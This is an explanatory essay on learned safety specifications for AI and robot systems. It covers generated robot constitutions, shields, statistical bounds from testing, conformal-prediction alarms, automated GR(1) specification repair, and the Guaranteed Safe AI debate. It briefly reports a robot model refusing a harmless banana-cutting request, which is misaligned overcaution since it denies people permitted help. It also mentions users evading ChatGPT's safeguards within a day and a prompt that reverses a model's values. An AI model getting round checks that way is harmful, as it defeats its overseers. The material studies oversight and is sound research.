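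Another program combines the rules into a constitution, a list of principles in plain language that becomes part of the robot's prompt. It can also amend the rules by having a language model repeatedly look for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and add a qualification. For example, a ban on injuring humans would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires it to minimise harm.

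Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on realistic dangers by turning reports of injuries from American hospitals into questions about whether an instruction was undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time without a constitution, 94.7% with the best generated one, and 87.6% with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The rules came from images and the questions from injury reports, so this tests whether the rules generalise. However, people had labelled only 163 of the injury questions, so the best constitution's improvement over having none amounts to about eight answers.

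The study's main result, 84.3% agreement across all its benchmarks, is an average of two conditions. The model behaved normally in one, and in the other it was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution.

| Constitution | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
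| Two written lines about a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |

Most of the apparent gain comes from the reversed condition. Without a constitution, the model had no fixed rules to rely on and also had to answer a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable. Under normal conditions, the generated rules added about four percentage points, and a short text that a person had started did slightly better. Detailed rules helped mainly when the model's judgement was compromised, since a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" keeps its meaning even if the model's values are reversed. But the amended constitution was about 300,000 characters long, too long for most people to review and slow for a robot to process.

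Sermanet and colleagues also tried a constitution in live video calls, where a model checked instructions against what the camera showed. The model correctly objected to using a knife on a person's hand, but in another call it refused to let someone cut a banana, citing a rule about fragile objects.

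## What can be guaranteed when the specification is learned?

When engineers call a system with a learned specification safe, they may mean that the system obeys the specification or that the specification captures what people need. A program can sometimes prove the first claim, but nobody can prove the second from data alone.

A car can satisfy its learned specification and still be unsafe. Suppose an engineer takes the rule against driving below 74 km/h that Baert and colleagues learned from motorway traffic, and builds a perfect shield around it, with an exact model of the car and no software errors. When the car approaches a stationary queue, the shield prevents it from braking below 74 km/h, and the car hits the queue at that speed or faster. The proof that the car satisfies its specification is still valid, even though a faulty shield would be safer here because it might let the car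 brake.

Even a proof that a system obeys its specification depends on a model of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple bound that allows for errors in this model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably obeys the specification for n steps in the model, then it does so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90%. A model can be accurate on average and still be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that errors in observations, memory or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, and can persist when the model is updated.

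More demonstrations of the same task often don't help identify the right constraint, because several constraints fit them equally well. Labels are more direct evidence, but they record only what the labellers thought of the runs they saw. If every labeller overlooks the same hazard, a specification that omits it will agree with all the labels.

### What a test without misses shows

Testing can limit how often a specification disagrees with the labels. Suppose the specification misses a share p of unsafe cases. The probability that it catches all of n independent unsafe cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

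1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a learned specification misses none of n unsafe test cases, its miss rate can be bounded at about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were higher than this, a test without misses would happen less than 5% of the time. After 300 unsafe cases without a miss, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 unsafe cases. The same formula applies to false alarms, with n counting safe cases instead.

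AutoSpec's rules missed none of the 38 unsafe coding runs that its results imply, which gives a bound of 7.6%. That bound is optimistic because Ma and colleagues took their unsafe runs from 25 categories of risk, with up to four from each, and a rule that catches one run in a category will probably catch the others. If it always did, the 38 runs would count as at most 25 independent cases, and the bound would be at least 11%. The bound also holds only if the cases are new to the learning program, which is doubtful for AutoSpec's main results. For the same reason, an engineer who finds a miss, adds a rule for it and repeats the test on the same cases can't use the formula on the second result.

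The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and concludes that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The formula gives 63% confidence in that bound, and 95% confidence in a bound of three failures per million miles. Either bound could become outdated if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them. Attackers are a harder problem because they look for cases the testers missed. The paper cites the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before its release. Users got around its safeguards within a day.

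A planner also selects among many plans, so it can be likely to choose an unsafe one even when the constraint rarely misses any. If 300 tests on unsafe plans produce no misses, the constraint could still miss up to 1% of such plans. At that rate, the planner in the earlier example, which ranks 100 unsafe plans above every safe one, would choose an unsafe plan with probability 63%.

### Conformal prediction

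Several of the robot filters described earlier set their thresholds using conformal prediction or a variant of it. This method turns a model's scores into decisions with a limited error rate, even if the model is bad.

Suppose a neural network gives each run a danger score, and an engineer wants to miss at most 5% of unsafe runs. The engineer collects 19 unsafe runs that the network wasn't trained on, and sets an alarm to go off at or above their lowest score. If the next unsafe run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The alarm misses it only if it scores below the other 19, which happens with probability at most 1/20. In general, with n unsafe runs and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 unsafe runs.

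A network that scores runs at random gets the same guarantee, but its threshold will be so low that the alarm also goes off for nearly every safe run. A better network reduces these false alarms but doesn't improve the guarantee.

The method assumes that the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent runs under constant conditions meet this assumption. New runs on a wet road violate it if the engineer collected the examples on a dry one, and so do plans that a planner selected because they passed the alarm. Cao and Bansal's filter relies less on constant conditions because it keeps adjusting its margin.

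The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have collected. A threshold set from one such set has about a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of missing more than 5% of unsafe runs. To be 95% confident that the threshold misses no more than 5%, the engineer would need 59 runs, the same number as in the test without misses. An alarm can also meet its average limit while missing most failures of one rare kind, as with the maze filters that Mootz and colleagues tested.

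### Repairing a specification after an assumption fails

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automate detecting when conditions change and updating the specification. GR(1) is a restricted form of linear temporal logic in which a specification lists assumptions about the environment and requirements that the system must meet if the assumptions hold. A program can build a shield from such a specification in polynomial time, which makes it practical to rebuild the shield while the system is running.

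Their first example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. It has two requirements:

- if the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step
- if there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.

The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the requirements contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action. The repair works as follows:

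1. A monitor checks each new observation against the assumptions. If one fails, it pauses the agent.
2. An inductive logic programming solver, the same one that AutoSpec uses, weakens the assumptions until they permit what happened.
3. Another program checks whether a shield can still meet every requirement. If so, it builds the new shield.
4. If not, it finds a way for the environment to force a violation. The solver uses this as a counterexample to weaken the requirements, and the check is repeated until a shield exists.

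In the mine example, the solver removes the broken assumption, and one of the requirements must then be weakened. The first requirement becomes "if the water is high *and there is no methane*, the pump must be on at the next step". Weakening the methane rule instead would have been just as logically consistent. Georgescu and colleagues chose between them by assuming that pumping during a methane leak is the greater danger.

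The agents trained in a simulated mine where high water and methane never occurred together, and were then evaluated in one where both could occur at once. The reward reflected electricity prices, the cost of switching the pump, and a penalty for high water. An episode counted as compliant if it met the repaired requirements throughout.

| Method | Reward in evaluation | Compliant episodes | Actions overridden |
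|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% | – |
| Agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% | – |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |

When the original shield had no permitted action, it did not restrict the agent. This happened in only about 1% of steps, but one violation was enough to make an episode non-compliant. The adaptive shield prevented these violations with little loss of reward. However, compliance is judged by the repaired rules themselves. If methane persists while the water rises, the adaptive shield keeps the pump off, and the episode counts as compliant even if the mine floods.

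They also considered requiring that high water always clears eventually. No shield can ensure this if the methane never goes away, so the engineer has to assume that there will always be another gap of at least two steps without methane. No finite log can disprove that assumption, so the monitor can only warn people when there hasn't been a gap for a long time.

The second test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers at four depths and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the evaluation it used two per step once its oxygen had fallen to 48. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield and in none with the adaptive shield. The average reward with the adaptive shield was 59, compared with 225 in training. A shield built in advance for the faster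 rate also prevented every failure, with an average reward of 76.

The repair dropped the requirement to rescue divers at the two deepest levels. At two units per step, a full tank of 64 units lasts 32 steps, and the return trips to those levels take 34 and 46 steps, so dropping the requirement was reasonable. A real rescue service would still want to make that decision itself.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that each repair permits the behaviour that broke the assumption, leaves requirements that a shield can meet, and never makes the assumptions or requirements stricter. In the worst case, the requirements could become so weak that the shield permits everything, although the solver tries smaller changes first. The proof therefore shows that the shield can obey whatever specification results. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a broader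 form of adaptation, in which agents keep refining both a predictive model and a symbolic version of it that a program can verify.

### Limits on what a program may change

The repair program can weaken any requirement without human approval. People can prevent this by writing a core of rules that the program can't edit, as Watanabe and colleagues do for their planner. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version for self-driving cars. In situations the engineers have modelled, the car follows a full rulebook, with some rules taking priority over others. In all other situations, a backup system enforces a smaller set of core rules that rests on weaker assumptions.

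Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, explains that a backup controller can make the proof easier because the engineer only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, rather than that the main controller is safe indefinitely. But a fixed core can become outdated like any other written rule. If the core had contained both of the original pump rules, the shield would have been stuck as soon as methane and high water occurred together.

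An engineer could also let the program add prohibitions but never relax them. A wrong label or a manipulated log then can't remove an existing protection, but false alarms accumulate. Under this rule, AutoSpec couldn't have added the exceptions that removed most of the coding agent's false alarms. If each of 50 updates wrongly blocked another 1% of the remaining safe actions, the system would eventually block about 40% of the safe actions it originally allowed.

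Adding prohibitions can also be dangerous. For example, the rule "never drive below 74 km/h" prevents the car from braking for a queue. Before adopting a new rule, the program should rebuild the shield and check that every state that used to be safe still has a safe action. This check would reject the speed rule if the written core includes "no collision" and the model includes queues.

If a person reviews each change, the program can propose both stricter and looser rules, but the review takes time. It is practical when there are few changes, as with AutoSpec and the program of Qu and colleagues. Reviewers asked to approve hundreds of changes may stop reading them. They also need to know what a change does, so the program should show them recorded runs on which the old and new rules give different results. The repair log for *Seaquest* is at least readable, and it lists both of the abandoned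 rescue goals.

A reasonable compromise is to let the program add a prohibition immediately if it passes the check, but to require a person's approval before relaxing one. The system then needs something safe to do while it waits for approval. A car can usually pull over and stop, but in the mine both pumping and not pumping can be dangerous, so people have to decide in advance which rule should give way.

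### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative evidence of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The evidence would come from a world model, a specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the risk. The paper ranks sources of specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

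| Level | Source of the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | the intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | natural language that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise |
| 4 | written logic with neural networks for some concepts |
| 5 | parts that an AI system writes and people audit |
| 6 | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
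| 7 | a complete account of what people want |

A robot constitution in plain language would be at level 2, and AutoSpec's rules would be at about level 5 if someone audited all of them. The proposal therefore ranks audited machine-written rules above simple hand-written ones. But the ranking assumes success, so it doesn't indicate which source is most likely to work.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put that effort directly into threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

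A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that some safety requirements are hard to specify. An engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a series of ordinary requests might also trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To write a rule against that, the engineer would need to know all the ways the program could harm the rest of the world.

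Ammann replies that a specification can be limited to one setting and state conservatively which situations are off limits. It doesn't need to cover everything people care about. On this view, the approach suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because safe conversation is too open-ended to specify. Ammann's example of a conservative rule is to approve a virus only if none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

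In a reply in the comments, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, gives an example of the difference between obeying a specification and having a correct one. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it makes only sequences on an approved list written by a biosafety board. The proof would not show that the sequences are harmless, which would depend on how well the board chose them.

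This answers the objection for machines with a narrow purpose, but it means accepting that the method can't yet specify safety for a general assistant. The guarantee is also conditional on the model, so it is useful to monitor at run time whether the model's assumptions still hold, as the mine shows. This answers another commenter, who argues that such monitoring would be pointless if one really believed in the guarantee.

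The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple, who had co-written the proposal and was then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why ARIA would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work. He wrote that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme later cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and prioritised cybersecurity.

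Ammann now directs the programme. In its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann also expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people state their requirements and that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. It is also funding research on how groups that disagree about acceptable risk can agree on a specification.
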